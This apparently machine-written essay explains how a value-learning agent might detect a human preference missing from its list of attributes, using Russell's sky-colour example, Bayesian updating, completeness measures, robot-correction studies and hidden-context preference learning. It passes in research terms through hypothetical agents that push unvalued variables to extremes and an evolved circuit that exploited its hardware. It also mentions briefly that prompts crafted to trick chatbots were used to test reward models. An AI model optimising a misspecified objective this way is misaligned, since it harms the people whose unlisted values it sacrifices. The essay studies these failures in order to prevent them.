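# Inferring an unanticipated human preference from choices that known attributes cannot explain

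## The sky-colour example and what the question asks

Value learning is the attempt to build an artificial agent that finds out what people want and then acts on it. The evidence usually comes from behaviour, such as what people buy, where they travel, and which of two options they choose. Designers typically begin with a list of attributes, meaning properties of a situation that people's preferences may depend on, and the agent learns how much each one matters. But people may care about something that isn't on the list. Could an agent discover a missing attribute from choices that the listed ones fail to explain? And could existing machine learning methods for finding hidden structure in data do this?

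Russell (2019) illustrates the problem with an example in *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of advanced AI. Harriet worries about the climate, and her robot, Robbie, starts with a long list of concerns she might have: sea level, global temperatures, rainfall, hurricanes, ozone, invasive species and deforestation. Robbie watches her choices and gradually refines its estimate of the weight she gives to each. But Harriet also cares about the colour of the sky, which is not on the list. Robbie will turn the sky orange if that lets it do even slightly better on the listed items.

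In one version of the example, an agent knows that people care about temperature and cost, and it compares two climate plans. One cuts emissions over several decades at great expense. The other spreads reflective particles through the stratosphere, and we assume that this cools the planet sooner, costs far less, and turns the blue daytime sky white. The agent recommends the particles, even if it predicts the whitening, because its model of human preferences attaches no value to the colour of the sky.

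### How an agent learns what people want

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes so that preferred outcomes score higher. (When it scores the states or steps of a task, researchers call it a reward function.) The simplest useful kind adds up attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

U(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + wₙaₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, a₁(x) is the amount of the first attribute in that outcome, and the weight w₁ measures how much people care about that attribute. We can learn about the weights from people's choices. Suppose a voter can have a full degree of cooling for three units of money or half a degree for one unit, and she chooses the full degree. If only temperature and cost matter to her, the extra half degree is worth more to her than two units of money, so a full degree is worth more than four.

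Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to whole courses of action, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Russell traces the idea in AI to his own 1998 paper and the first algorithms to his work with Andrew Ng in 2000, and notes that the economist Thomas Sargent was estimating decision processes from behaviour in 1978. Some of this work aims only at imitation. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on the more demanding project, points out that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas an agent with an explicit utility function could pursue what people care about more capably than they do. A missing attribute is dangerous in this more ambitious kind of agent. An agent that copies people will leave the sky alone because they have, but that protection is lost when an agent searches for better plans than anyone has tried.

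People also make mistakes, and an agent that took every choice as perfect evidence would soon run into contradictions. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice model, which gives better options a higher probability without making them certain:

P(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Σ exp(βU(y))

The sum runs over all the options y on offer, including x. Beta (β) measures how closely choices follow utility. When β is 1 and two options differ in utility by 1, the person chooses the better one about 73 per cent of the time; if they differ by 3, she chooses it about 95 per cent of the time. When β is zero, she is equally likely to choose any option.

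The agent's hypothesis space is the set of all utility functions it can consider. For the climate agent, this set contains every combination of a weight on temperature and a weight on cost. There are infinitely many such combinations, but none includes the colour of the sky.

### Why an omitted attribute stays omitted

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence, and revises it as the evidence comes in. Russell's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the robot's side of the problem in these terms, with a prior over the human's payoffs that the robot updates as the two interact. The rule for updating is Bayes' rule:

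P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the data if hypothesis h is true, and the second is the prior probability of h. If the prior is zero, the product is zero, however well h predicts the data. That zero is then the prior for the next observation, so the product is zero again.

Worryingly, the probability must still be distributed among the values the robot considers possible. In Russell's example, a paperclip and a staple are together worth a dollar to Harriet, with the paperclip at 12 cents and the staple at 88. Robbie is certain that the paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents. It offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. To Robbie, this looks like a mistake, since even if a paperclip is worth only 25 cents, she is turning down a dollar's worth of paperclips to keep a 75-cent staple. The mistake would be larger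 if a paperclip were worth 30 cents, so Robbie treats her refusal as evidence for 25.

Under the noisy-choice model, with utility measured in cents and β set at 0.1, Harriet should refuse about 7.6 per cent of the time if the paperclip is worth 25 cents and about 0.7 per cent of the time if it is worth 30 cents. Each refusal therefore multiplies the odds of 25 against 30 by roughly eleven, and ten refusals in a row multiply them by more than thirty billion. Robbie becomes almost certain that the paperclip is worth 25 cents, which is more than double its true value. The hypothesis that Robbie excluded, 12 cents, would explain Harriet's repeated refusals, since it predicts that she will refuse about 98 per cent of the time.

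The climate agent is in the same position. Leaving an attribute out of a weighted sum is mathematically the same as including it with a weight of zero and being certain of that weight. If people's choices do depend on the sky, the agent will attribute the effect to whichever combination of temperature, cost and human error best fits those choices.

Russell's answer is that Robbie should rule nothing out in advance. This is easy when the preference is a single number. Harriet might be willing to pay to have staples removed, and a bell curve over all exchange rates, including negative ones, allows for this. It is harder if she values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, because no single number describes that preference. When attributes are missing, the difficulty has no obvious limit, because Robbie's initial uncertainty would have to allow for an unbounded number of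 unknown ones. Then, if the known attributes cannot explain Harriet's decisions, Robbie can infer that something else is influencing them and try to find out what it is.

Russell wrote in 2019 that he knew of no working example of such a robot, although he thought the general idea fell within current thinking about machine learning. For the mathematics, he points to work on learning with infinitely many irrelevant attributes. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of the book, summarises the proposal as "(somehow)" allowing for the addition of previously unknown features. The "(somehow)" is fair. An agent can easily assign a little probability to "Harriet cares about something else", but to update it by Bayes' rule, the agent also needs the probability of her choices if that were true. It cannot work that out without some idea of how the "something else" differs from one option to the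 next.

### What an omission costs

A utility function that includes nine of the ten attributes people care about may give them much less than nine tenths of what they want. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why, quoting Russell's 2014 observation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Soares compares this with the linear programming theorem that a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the region of possible solutions (or along an edge). The best solution to a goal tends to lie at the limit of what is possible, and an agent whose goal includes no information about the sky has no reason to avoid corners where the sky is ruined.

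In a small example, an agent has ten units of money to divide among cooling, flood defences and keeping the sky blue. People's utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each further unit spent on anything adds a little less than the one before. At the start, two units go to cooling, two to flood defences and six to the sky, which gives people a utility of about 5.28. The agent's utility function has no term for the sky, so it moves those six units to the other two, split equally. Its own utility rises by more than half, from 2.83 to 4.47, but people's utility falls by 15 per cent, also to 4.47. They would have been better off without the agent, even though it improved both of the things it was told about. An equal division among all three would have given them 5.48.

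The size of people's loss depends on the shape of their utility function. With logarithms in place of the square roots, the loss would grow without limit as spending on the sky approached zero. The result also depends on a conflict between the attributes. If no method of cooling affected the sky and no money spent on the sky could go elsewhere, the agent would have no reason to change the sky, and the omission would do no harm, which is why Russell's sentence needs the word "often". When the attributes do conflict, the size of the conflict hardly matters, because an agent that gives the sky zero weight would accept any change in it for the smallest improvement in temperature.

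Designers can add items to the list by hand, but this helps only with omissions that somebody has already noticed. In Pomeroy's interview *The promises and perils of AI*, Russell imagines an AI system that reverses ocean acidification with a catalytic reaction that consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If we add atmospheric oxygen to the objective, the next plan poisons the fish, and if we add the fish, the seaweed is still missing. Soares similarly objects that each prohibition closes only one causal path, so the system moves to the nearest path that is still open.

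### Three kinds of ignorance

"The agent does not know that people care about the sky" can describe three quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the mildest case, sky colour is on the agent's list and only its weight is unknown. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can infer the weight from suitable choices. Until then, the agent also has a reason to be careful. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a robot will generally avoid changing attributes whose value it does not know, and Russell tells Pomeroy that a system uncertain about its objective would ask permission before using up the oxygen. Both kinds of caution depend on the agent being uncertain about the attribute's weight, so an agent certain that the weight is zero would have no such reason to be careful.

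A more awkward case arises when the agent can represent the attribute but does not consider that people may value it. In Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and its reward function counts only being at the door. The shortest path runs through a vase. The robot predicts that the vase will break, but its reward function does not penalise breaking it. Similarly, the climate agent foresees a white sky and recommends the particles anyway. Its model of the world already contains the sky's colour, but it needs a reason to include that variable in its utility function. Finding one is not simple, because a detailed model of the world contains a vast number of variables and people are indifferent to nearly all of them.

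Finally, the agent may be unable to represent the attribute at all. Its climate model might track temperature, rainfall and spending in each region but have no variable for the light that reaches the ground. No choice of weights will then help, because there is no variable to weight. Soares describes a real case in which a description lacked a relevant variable. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to develop an oscillating circuit. In an abstract simulation with all the features that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator. On the physical hardware, it turned the circuit tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. An agent can also lose an attribute that it once had. Soares imagines a system that learns to value diamond by counting carbon atoms. If it then adopts a nuclear physics whose basic objects are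 protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon anywhere.

An agent built on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text, can certainly represent blue skies, because its training text mentions them in poems, travel brochures and complaints about smog. Whether it considers them depends on how its designers use the model. If they ask it to list the main concerns in climate policy and then fit weights to the list, sky colour may well be absent because, as Russell points out, climate scientists do not usually list it. Sky colour would then be an attribute that the agent can represent but does not consider. If the designers instead let everything in the text inform the prior, sky colour is included with an unknown weight. Russell suggests something close to this in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*,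 where he says that machines could build a general prior about human preferences from books and novels and refine it for each individual.

Soares anticipated the difficulty in 2015, when he wrote that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the data it needs, provided someone asks the right question. If someone asked a current language model whether people would mind a permanently white sky, its answer would very probably be that many would. The sky is therefore an easier case now than when Russell chose it, but preferences that nobody has put into words are as hard to infer as they were then.

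### Whether the attribute ever varied

People may care about the colour of the sky, but their choices can show this only if the colour differed among their options.

This follows from the noisy-choice model. Let V(x) be the utility of option x from everything except the sky, let s be the colour of the sky on some numerical scale, and let w be the weight that people give it. If s is the same for every option, each option has utility V(x) + ws. Multiplying this by β and exponentiating gives exp(βV(x)) × exp(βws). The second factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the choice probability, so it cancels, and the probability doesn't depend on w. By Bayes' rule, the agent's beliefs about w therefore stay the same however many such choices it sees.

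The sky's colour has to vary among the options within a single choice. A blue Monday and a grey Tuesday are not enough if nothing people could do on Monday affected which sky they had. The exception is when attributes interact. If a picnic is worth more under a blue sky, the sky adds value to the options that include a picnic and none to the others. It then no longer cancels out when the options are compared, and people's habit of going outdoors on clear days gives a little evidence of what they think of the sky.

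In an example from Soares, a system maximises the number of human-shaped objects showing signs of happiness. In nearly all of human experience, such objects have been people, about two metres tall and of full moral worth. These two crucial attributes, size and moral worth, hardly varied while the number did, so ordinary experience offers little evidence about how much they matter. Yet the system would reach the largest numbers by making tiny mechanical imitations with no moral worth.

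The sky falls somewhere in between. People choose homes and holidays partly by the weather, so they have often chosen between blue skies and grey ones. An agent could look for a preference for blue skies in what people pay, though blue skies tend to come with warmth and sunshine. But no one has ever had the option of a permanently white sky over the whole planet. An agent that learned from hotel bookings that people like blue skies would still have to extrapolate from a grey fortnight to a permanent change.

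In theory, rich enough data would remove the problem. *What is ambitious value learning?* allows the learner, for the sake of argument, to place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with false memories of the life that led there, and observe what she does. The learner could then vary any attribute, including the colour of every sky on Earth. The essay calls these "really powerful assumptions". An agent that has only the choices people have actually made can hope to find a missing attribute only if it influenced those choices. The agent's first task is to notice that its known attributes do not account for what people do.

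## Testing whether the known attributes explain the choices

An agent may mistake people's choices for carelessness even when they care more about a missing attribute than about anything on its list. Suppose that residents choose many times between two climate plans, A and B. In every pair, A is better by 1 unit of utility on cost and cooling combined. In half of the pairs, A also whitens the sky, which residents weigh at minus 2, so A is worse overall by 1. With β at 1, the noisy-choice model predicts that residents will choose A with probability 0.731 when the sky stays blue and 0.269 when it turns white. Across all the pairs, they choose A half the time, as they would if they were choosing at random.

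An agent that knows only about cost and cooling sees the same comparison every time. Its model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which equals one half only if β is zero. The agent therefore concludes that residents choose at random and that their choices reveal nothing about what they want.

We can measure what the agent is missing with log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. The agent scores 0.693, the same as tossing a coin, while a model that includes the sky scores 0.582. To check whether this gap of 0.111 is more than luck, we can use a likelihood-ratio test, which multiplies the gap by twice the number of choices. For one extra weight, a result above 10.83 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand. Fifty choices give about 11.1 on average, so they have roughly an even chance of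 exceeding that threshold. A little over 90 choices would raise the chance to nine in ten.

This is a small amount of data for such a serious omission, but the agent can run the test only if it has a record of which plans whiten the sky. Without that record, it needs a way to detect that something is missing without knowing what it is.

### Contradictory choices

The oldest such sign is a contradiction. Economists look for contradictions using revealed-preference theory, which infers preferences from what people choose. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2026), Benavoli and Azzimonti define a consistent preference as one that is asymmetric and negatively transitive. Asymmetry means that nobody who prefers x to y also prefers y to x. Negative transitivity means that if x is no better than z, and z is no better than y, then x is no better than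 y. Together these properties rule out cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. If a preference over a finite set of options has both properties, some utility function represents it.

The economist Sydney Afriat applied this idea to purchases. For example, a town might buy cooling and flood defences. In the first year, a unit of cooling costs 1 and a unit of flood defences costs 2. The town spends 5 on one unit of cooling and two of flood defences, although two of cooling and one of flood defences would have cost only 4. In the second year the prices swap, and the town spends 5 on two units of cooling and one of flood defences, although its first-year purchase would now have cost only 4. If more of either good is always better, no utility function over the two goods can explain both purchases.

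Afriat's theorem, from 1967, covers any finite list of prices and purchases. Some utility function in which more is better explains the whole list if and only if the list contains no contradiction of this sort, including through a longer chain of purchases. Afriat also proposed measuring how bad a contradiction is by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove it. The town's budgets would have to fall to 80 per cent of their size.

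A missing attribute could explain the town's behaviour. If the first year's cooling programme whitened the sky and the second year's did not, the town had good reason to buy little cooling when it was cheap and more when it was expensive. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the utility function to show that the known attributes don't explain the choices, which is an advantage over fitting weights.

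The test works less well when people choose noisily. If we show a resident the same pair of plans twice, she will give different answers 39 per cent of the time, even though her utility function hasn't changed. If the agent can't tell the whitening pairs from the others, and treats all of them as repeats of one pair, it will find different answers 50 per cent of the time. Only the 11-point difference comes from the whitening of the sky. Benavoli and Azzimonti also mention people who cannot tell apart two options of nearly equal utility, and people with several conflicting utility functions. Either could produce contradictions even if the list of attributes were complete.

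Consistent choices don't show that the list of known attributes is complete. If every plan that cools quickly also whitens the sky, residents who avoid white skies will seem to care little about speed. That preference is coherent, so the agent will find a utility function that fits their choices and will have no reason to look for a missing attribute.

### What a better predictor could have known

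An agent interpreting people's noisy choices needs to know how predictable those choices are. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes two reasons why a model predicts badly. The model may combine its inputs in the wrong way, in which case it needs a better formula. Or the inputs may contain too little information, in which case no formula will help and researchers have to measure something new.

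To tell these apart, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model with the best possible predictor that uses the same inputs. They define its completeness as the share of the achievable improvement that the model achieves:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as guessing at random. A lookup table with one row for each combination of inputs provides an estimate of the lowest achievable error. Each row stores the average response from one part of the data, and that average is used to predict responses in another part, so that memorising chance patterns doesn't make the estimated error too low.

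One test used data in which 179 students in Zurich had put a cash value on each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that people value a lottery at its average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains, reduced this to 67.38. The lookup table's error was 65.58, so prospect theory was 95 per cent complete, and a better formula with the same inputs could have reduced the error very little further.

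The result was very different when people tried to write down sequences of eight coin flips that looked random. In predicting the eighth flip from the first seven, guessing a probability of one half gave an error of 0.25, the better of two psychological theories gave 0.2492, and the lookup table gave 0.2441. The theory was only about 14 per cent complete (the paper's introduction gives 24, but the errors in its results table imply 14). Because the three errors are so close, nobody could have known how much structure the theory had missed without the lookup table.

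The climate agent can't use this ratio to discover that residents care about the sky if the lookup table has only the agent's own inputs. In the two-plan example, cost and cooling are the same in every pair, so the table has a single row, which predicts that residents will choose A half the time. The table and the agent both score 0.693, so no improvement is achievable and the ratio is zero divided by zero. A neural network of any size would do no better with the same inputs.

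The predictor needs inputs that the agent's model lacks. If we give the predictor the full text of each plan, it can learn that residents tend to reject plans that mention reflective particles, and its score can fall to 0.582. The agent has then found a residual, which is the predictable part of people's choices that the known attributes do not predict. The agent knows that the residents are not choosing at random, but it doesn't yet know that the residual concerns the sky, because "reflective particles" could be a proxy for many things.

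The omission is easier to overlook if A whitens the sky in only a quarter of the pairs. Residents then choose A about 62 per cent of the time, and the agent estimates β at 0.47 instead of 1. Its log loss is 0.666, slightly better than a coin toss. From this alone, the agent would probably conclude that residents like cheap cooling but choose somewhat carelessly. But the better predictor's log loss is 0.582, so the agent's model is only 24 per cent complete.

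Fudenberg and colleagues make this kind of comparison with the coin flips. A lookup table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59 per cent of the full table's improvement. The other 41 per cent must come from the order of the flips, the only information the smaller table lacked. An agent can likewise compare a predictor that uses only its known attributes with one that uses a richer description of each option. Both predictors should be flexible, because if the agent uses its own weighted sum as the first one, some of the gap may come from a poor formula. If people mind a second unit of cost more than the first, for instance, the weighted sum would leave a gap even if they cared only about cost and cooling.

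Even a rich description may omit something important. When Fudenberg and colleagues used some of the students' answers to sort them into three groups, the lookup table's error on the lotteries fell from 65.58 to 55.45. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different divisions of the data. Still, it suggests that adding information about the person reduced error far more than any improvement to prospect theory could have, although the theory had looked 95 per cent complete. A completeness score cannot reveal such omissions because it measures only how well a model uses the inputs it is given.

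Liang reports that several other studies have found economic models nearly complete, both for choices among risky options and for cooperation in a repeated game. She adds that lookup tables work for laboratory data, where many people face the same question, but not for most data from ordinary life, where almost every row would hold a single case. For such data, researchers use a flexible machine-learning algorithm to approximate the best predictor. The algorithm may also miss a pattern, so a small gap is weaker evidence than a large one.

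#### Too little data, and too much flexibility

Small samples can produce a spurious residual. If we fit ten irrelevant attributes to 50 choices, the log loss on those same choices will fall by about 0.1 on average, almost as much as it falls when we add the sky. On new choices, the ten attributes would make the predictions worse by about the same amount, so the agent should always test on choices it did not use for fitting. Similarly, an agent that tests a thousand irrelevant variables, each at the 0.001 level, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

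Testing on new choices removes most false alarms, but it can miss a real pattern when there is too little data. With a tenth of the coin-flip data (roughly 2,200 sequences spread over 128 possible openings), the lookup table's error was 0.2592, worse than guessing. It did not beat guessing until it had 30 per cent of the data. An agent that stopped at the first tenth would have found no residual, even though the behaviour was predictable.

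High completeness is also weaker evidence for a model that could have fitted almost any data. Fudenberg and colleagues concede that their lottery data cannot show whether prospect theory matches real behaviour or is merely flexible enough to imitate the lookup table. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure called restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that restrictiveness depends on how well a model can approximate synthetic data sets, so a model that fits them all has ruled out very little. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) builds a similar penalty into completeness itself, lowering a theory's score if many of the settings it permits fit badly. A model with enough adjustable parts could absorb the effect of the sky into some strange combination of cost and cooling, leaving the agent no residual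 to investigate.

### When the estimate of beta falls

In the two-plan example, the agent's estimate of β has dropped to zero, which is already one warning. Designers often lose this warning by fixing β in advance. With β fixed at 1, the agent would instead shrink its weights on cost and cooling until A seemed no better than B.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have a robot estimate β and the weights together. Their robot is an arm with seven joints that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. It knows about three attributes of a path: how efficiently the arm moves, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far it stays from the laptop. A person demonstrates the task by guiding the arm, and the robot applies the noisy-choice model to whole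 paths, with costs in place of utilities. Its belief b is a probability for every combination of β and θ, where θ is a list of weights on the three attributes. Each demonstrated path x updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Doubling every weight and halving β would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a low β is meaningful only if the scale of the weights is fixed. The researchers fix it by allowing only weight vectors of length one. They also approximate the continuous ranges of the weights and β with 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and they use 1,500 sampled paths to represent all the paths the person could have chosen.

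If some list of weights explains the demonstration well, the robot assigns high probability to those weights together with a high β. If no list does, the robot spreads probability over all of them at the lowest values of β. The designers can set a threshold and have the robot stop and ask for help when the most likely β falls below it for every list. The robot can also ignore the demonstration. When β is zero, every list of weights predicts the demonstration equally well, so Bayes' rule does not change the robot's belief about the weights.

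Twelve people gave demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, a preference the robot's known attributes could explain, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. All twelve combined also gave the right weights, but the most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for one especially good demonstration, because two people had moved the cup too near the laptop. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the known attributes could not explain, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over the weights at the lowest values of β, as the method needs it to.

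The test failed when the researchers changed the person's starting position. Some paths that avoided the body now avoided the laptop too, and the robot became highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. In these demonstrations, distance from the body (the missing attribute) varied with distance from the laptop (a known one), so the known attribute explained the choices well enough and β stayed high. The other demonstrations, which avoided the body but went close to the laptop, kept the robot's overall confidence lower. The climate agent would make the same mistake if the plans that whitened the sky were nearly always the cheapest ones.

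Another result was close to a false alarm, even though the robot already had the attribute people had in mind, closeness to the table. The robot measured closeness by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to the table immediately and slid it along. Most people lowered it gradually. The robot's estimate was still uncertain after one demonstration, and it needed all twelve to recover the right weights.

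#### Learning from a push

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, had earlier applied the idea to physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. A robot has to respond to a push almost immediately, and updating the full belief takes too long. Instead, the robot works out which known attributes the push changed and finds the smallest push that would have produced the same changes. It then estimates β from the difference in effort:

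β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In this formula, u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, and k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary. If someone wants the cup nearer the table, she will push roughly straight down, so the difference between u and u* is small and β is large. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it, so she probably wanted something else. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to the probability that the known attributes explain the push.

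In recorded pushes from 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the attribute that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Another 12 people then did four tasks in a live experiment. In two of the tasks, the model lacked the attribute that needed correcting, which was the cup's height above the table in one and its angle in the other. In those two tasks, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired path than a robot that learned from every push (p = 0.001). In the other two, where the model included the relevant attribute, the two robots did equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, but their ratings of how well the two robots completed the tasks and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

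The 2020 paper reports the same experiment with the same statistics, so it does not independently confirm the result. The conditions also favoured the robot. The researchers told participants which behaviour to correct and showed them the desired path. They had also calibrated the robot beforehand on pushes for which they already knew whether the relevant attribute was missing. A robot in someone's kitchen would have no such labels for attributes its designers had forgotten.

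Estimating β kept the robot from learning the wrong preference, but it did not teach the robot the right one. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the method does not let the robot "magically learn the correct behavior that the user desires". Without the missing attribute in its model, the robot can detect only that it has misunderstood the person. In 2018 they wrote that a robot should ideally also identify the missing attribute and add it to its model. In later methods, people teach the robot the attribute directly.

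A low β may not mean that an attribute is missing, because it has other possible causes. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a missing attribute from a wrong model of how people choose. In the two-plan example, the agent would infer a β of zero whether residents tossed coins or cared deeply about the sky. It can tell the two groups apart only by separating the pairs in which a plan would whiten the sky from the other pairs. Among the whitening pairs, residents who care about the sky choose the plan with better cost and cooling only 27 per cent of the time. Random error can lower the rate of choosing the better plan towards 50 per cent, but not below it.

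Bobu and colleagues consider another limitation more fundamental. If a robot can choose from a very large range of utility functions, one of them will probably fit any single demonstration, and β will stay high. The robot then needs many demonstrations in varied conditions before it can rule out all the wrong functions. A more flexible model is less likely to lack the attribute that explains the person's choices, but if it does, the gap is harder to detect.

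### When people disagree about the missing attribute

So far, all the residents have disliked a white sky equally. Suppose instead that half of them weigh it at minus 2 and the other half, who perhaps dislike glare, weigh it at plus 2. When A whitens the sky, the first group chooses A 27 per cent of the time and the second group 95 per cent, which averages to 61 per cent. When A leaves the sky alone, both groups choose A 73 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, the sky seems to matter only a little, although everyone cares about it as much as before. Even an agent with a record of the sky would now need about 660 choices, instead of 50, for an even chance of detecting the sky's effect at the 0.001 level. If the agent fitted a single weight for everyone, its estimate would be about minus 0.55, which is wrong for every resident.

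The same problem arises with chatbots, which developers commonly train by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that score well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context may be an attribute of the situation, such as the day of the week, or of the person, such as income.

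In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose that four fifths of students lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and the rest gain 10. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2, but students prefer the answer without them in four out of five comparisons.

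Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning, given unlimited data on all pairs of options, ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The Borda count doesn't measure how strongly each person feels. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. An agent with only comparisons, however many, would therefore be unable to weigh a few people's strong preference for a blue sky against many people's mild preference for a cheaper plan.

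Their method for detecting hidden context gives each response a range of utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the model learns a mean and a variance for each response, and it predicts that people will prefer a to b with this probability:

P(a over b) = F((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

F is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is a mean and σ² is a variance. If people disagree about a response, the model can fit their comparisons by giving that response a large variance. The statistic r² is the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the means. The inputs do not account for the rest. In a synthetic test, a hidden variable affected only the options in the top fifth of a scale, and the model assigned high variances to those options. An agent could use these variances to find where a missing attribute matters before knowing what it is.

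The researchers then tried the method on real comparisons of chatbot responses. In half of the data, people had judged which response was more helpful, and in the other half, which was less harmful. The reward model's input did not include which question people had answered. The model had an r² of 0.89 when trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 when trained only on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when trained on both. A second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to several utility levels for each response, had r² values of 0.63 and 0.53 on the separate sets and 0.41 on the combination.

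The method detected the missing attribute without any label for it, and the researchers also used the result to guard against harmful answers. They collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving such answers and measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. The rate fell to 13.4 per cent when they used the second version of their method and scored each response near the bottom of its range of utilities. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2 per cent compared with 68.2. A climate agent could score plans the same way to avoid those that some residents might strongly dislike, even before it knew the reason.

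But the drop in r² was informative because the researchers had separate data sets to compare with the mixture. An agent that had seen only the mixture would have had no higher figure to compare it with. No particular value of r² marks a data set as incomplete, since the second version scored 0.53 on harmlessness data alone and the first version also scored 0.53 on the mixture. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count people's errors of judgement as a form of hidden context. A low r² may therefore mean that the model lacks an attribute people care about, or that people judged the responses badly.

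## Ruling out mistakes, false beliefs and constraints

Suppose the climate agent has found the residual in the two-plan example. Plan A is always better by 1 unit on cost and cooling, yet residents choose it 73 per cent of the time when it doesn't use reflective particles and only 27 per cent of the time when it does. A weight of minus 2 on white skies would explain this difference, but so would several things unrelated to the sky.

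Residents may distrust anything new. If A is unfamiliar in exactly the pairs in which it whitens the sky, a penalty of 2 on unfamiliar plans also predicts that residents choose A 27 per cent of the time, so more such pairs cannot distinguish distrust of new plans from dislike of a white sky. Offering a familiar plan that whitens the sky and has the same advantage of 1 on cost and cooling would distinguish them. Residents would choose it 73 per cent of the time if they mind only unfamiliarity, and 27 per cent if they mind the white sky.

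They may also be wrong about how well the particles work. If they underestimate the cooling by an amount worth 2 units, they will again choose A 27 per cent of the time.

Residents may instead know something the agent doesn't. Suppose A's extra cooling is worth 4 units and its extra cost subtracts 3. The agent wrongly assumes that the government will finish whatever it starts, but residents remember that it abandoned half of its earlier particle programmes after spending the money. To them the extra cooling is worth only 2 on average, so A is worse than B by 1.

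Finally, some residents may not have had the option of choosing A. If A was missing from 63 per cent of ballots whenever it used particles, and residents who could choose it did so at the usual rate of 73 per cent, the overall rate would be 27 per cent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports a finding by Freedman and colleagues that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases.

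These explanations all predict the same votes, but the agent should respond to them differently. It should keep the sky blue if residents dislike white skies, tell them about the cooling if they have underestimated it, and correct its forecast if the government tends to abandon such programmes. If A was missing from most ballots, the agent has learned nothing about what residents think of particles.

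### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

An agent cannot work out which explanation is right, however long it watches people, unless it starts with some assumptions about how people make decisions. Mindermann and Armstrong proved this in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and errors. Its output is her policy π, a complete account of what she does in every situation:

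p(R) = π

The agent has to recover p and R from the policy π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the best case for the agent, in which it already knows all of π. It can then predict everything she will do and would learn nothing from observing her further.

Suppose for simplicity that a resident always chooses A when the sky stays blue and always chooses B when A would whiten it. We can say that she dislikes white skies and chooses well. But we can also say that she wants nothing, with a reward of zero for every outcome, and that her planner is a fixed rule of choosing A in the blue pairs and B in the white ones. Because this rule does not depend on the reward, it would produce the same choices under any other reward function, so every reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

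Mindermann and Armstrong argue that an agent that prefers simpler explanations would favour the fixed rule, even though that rule seems contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

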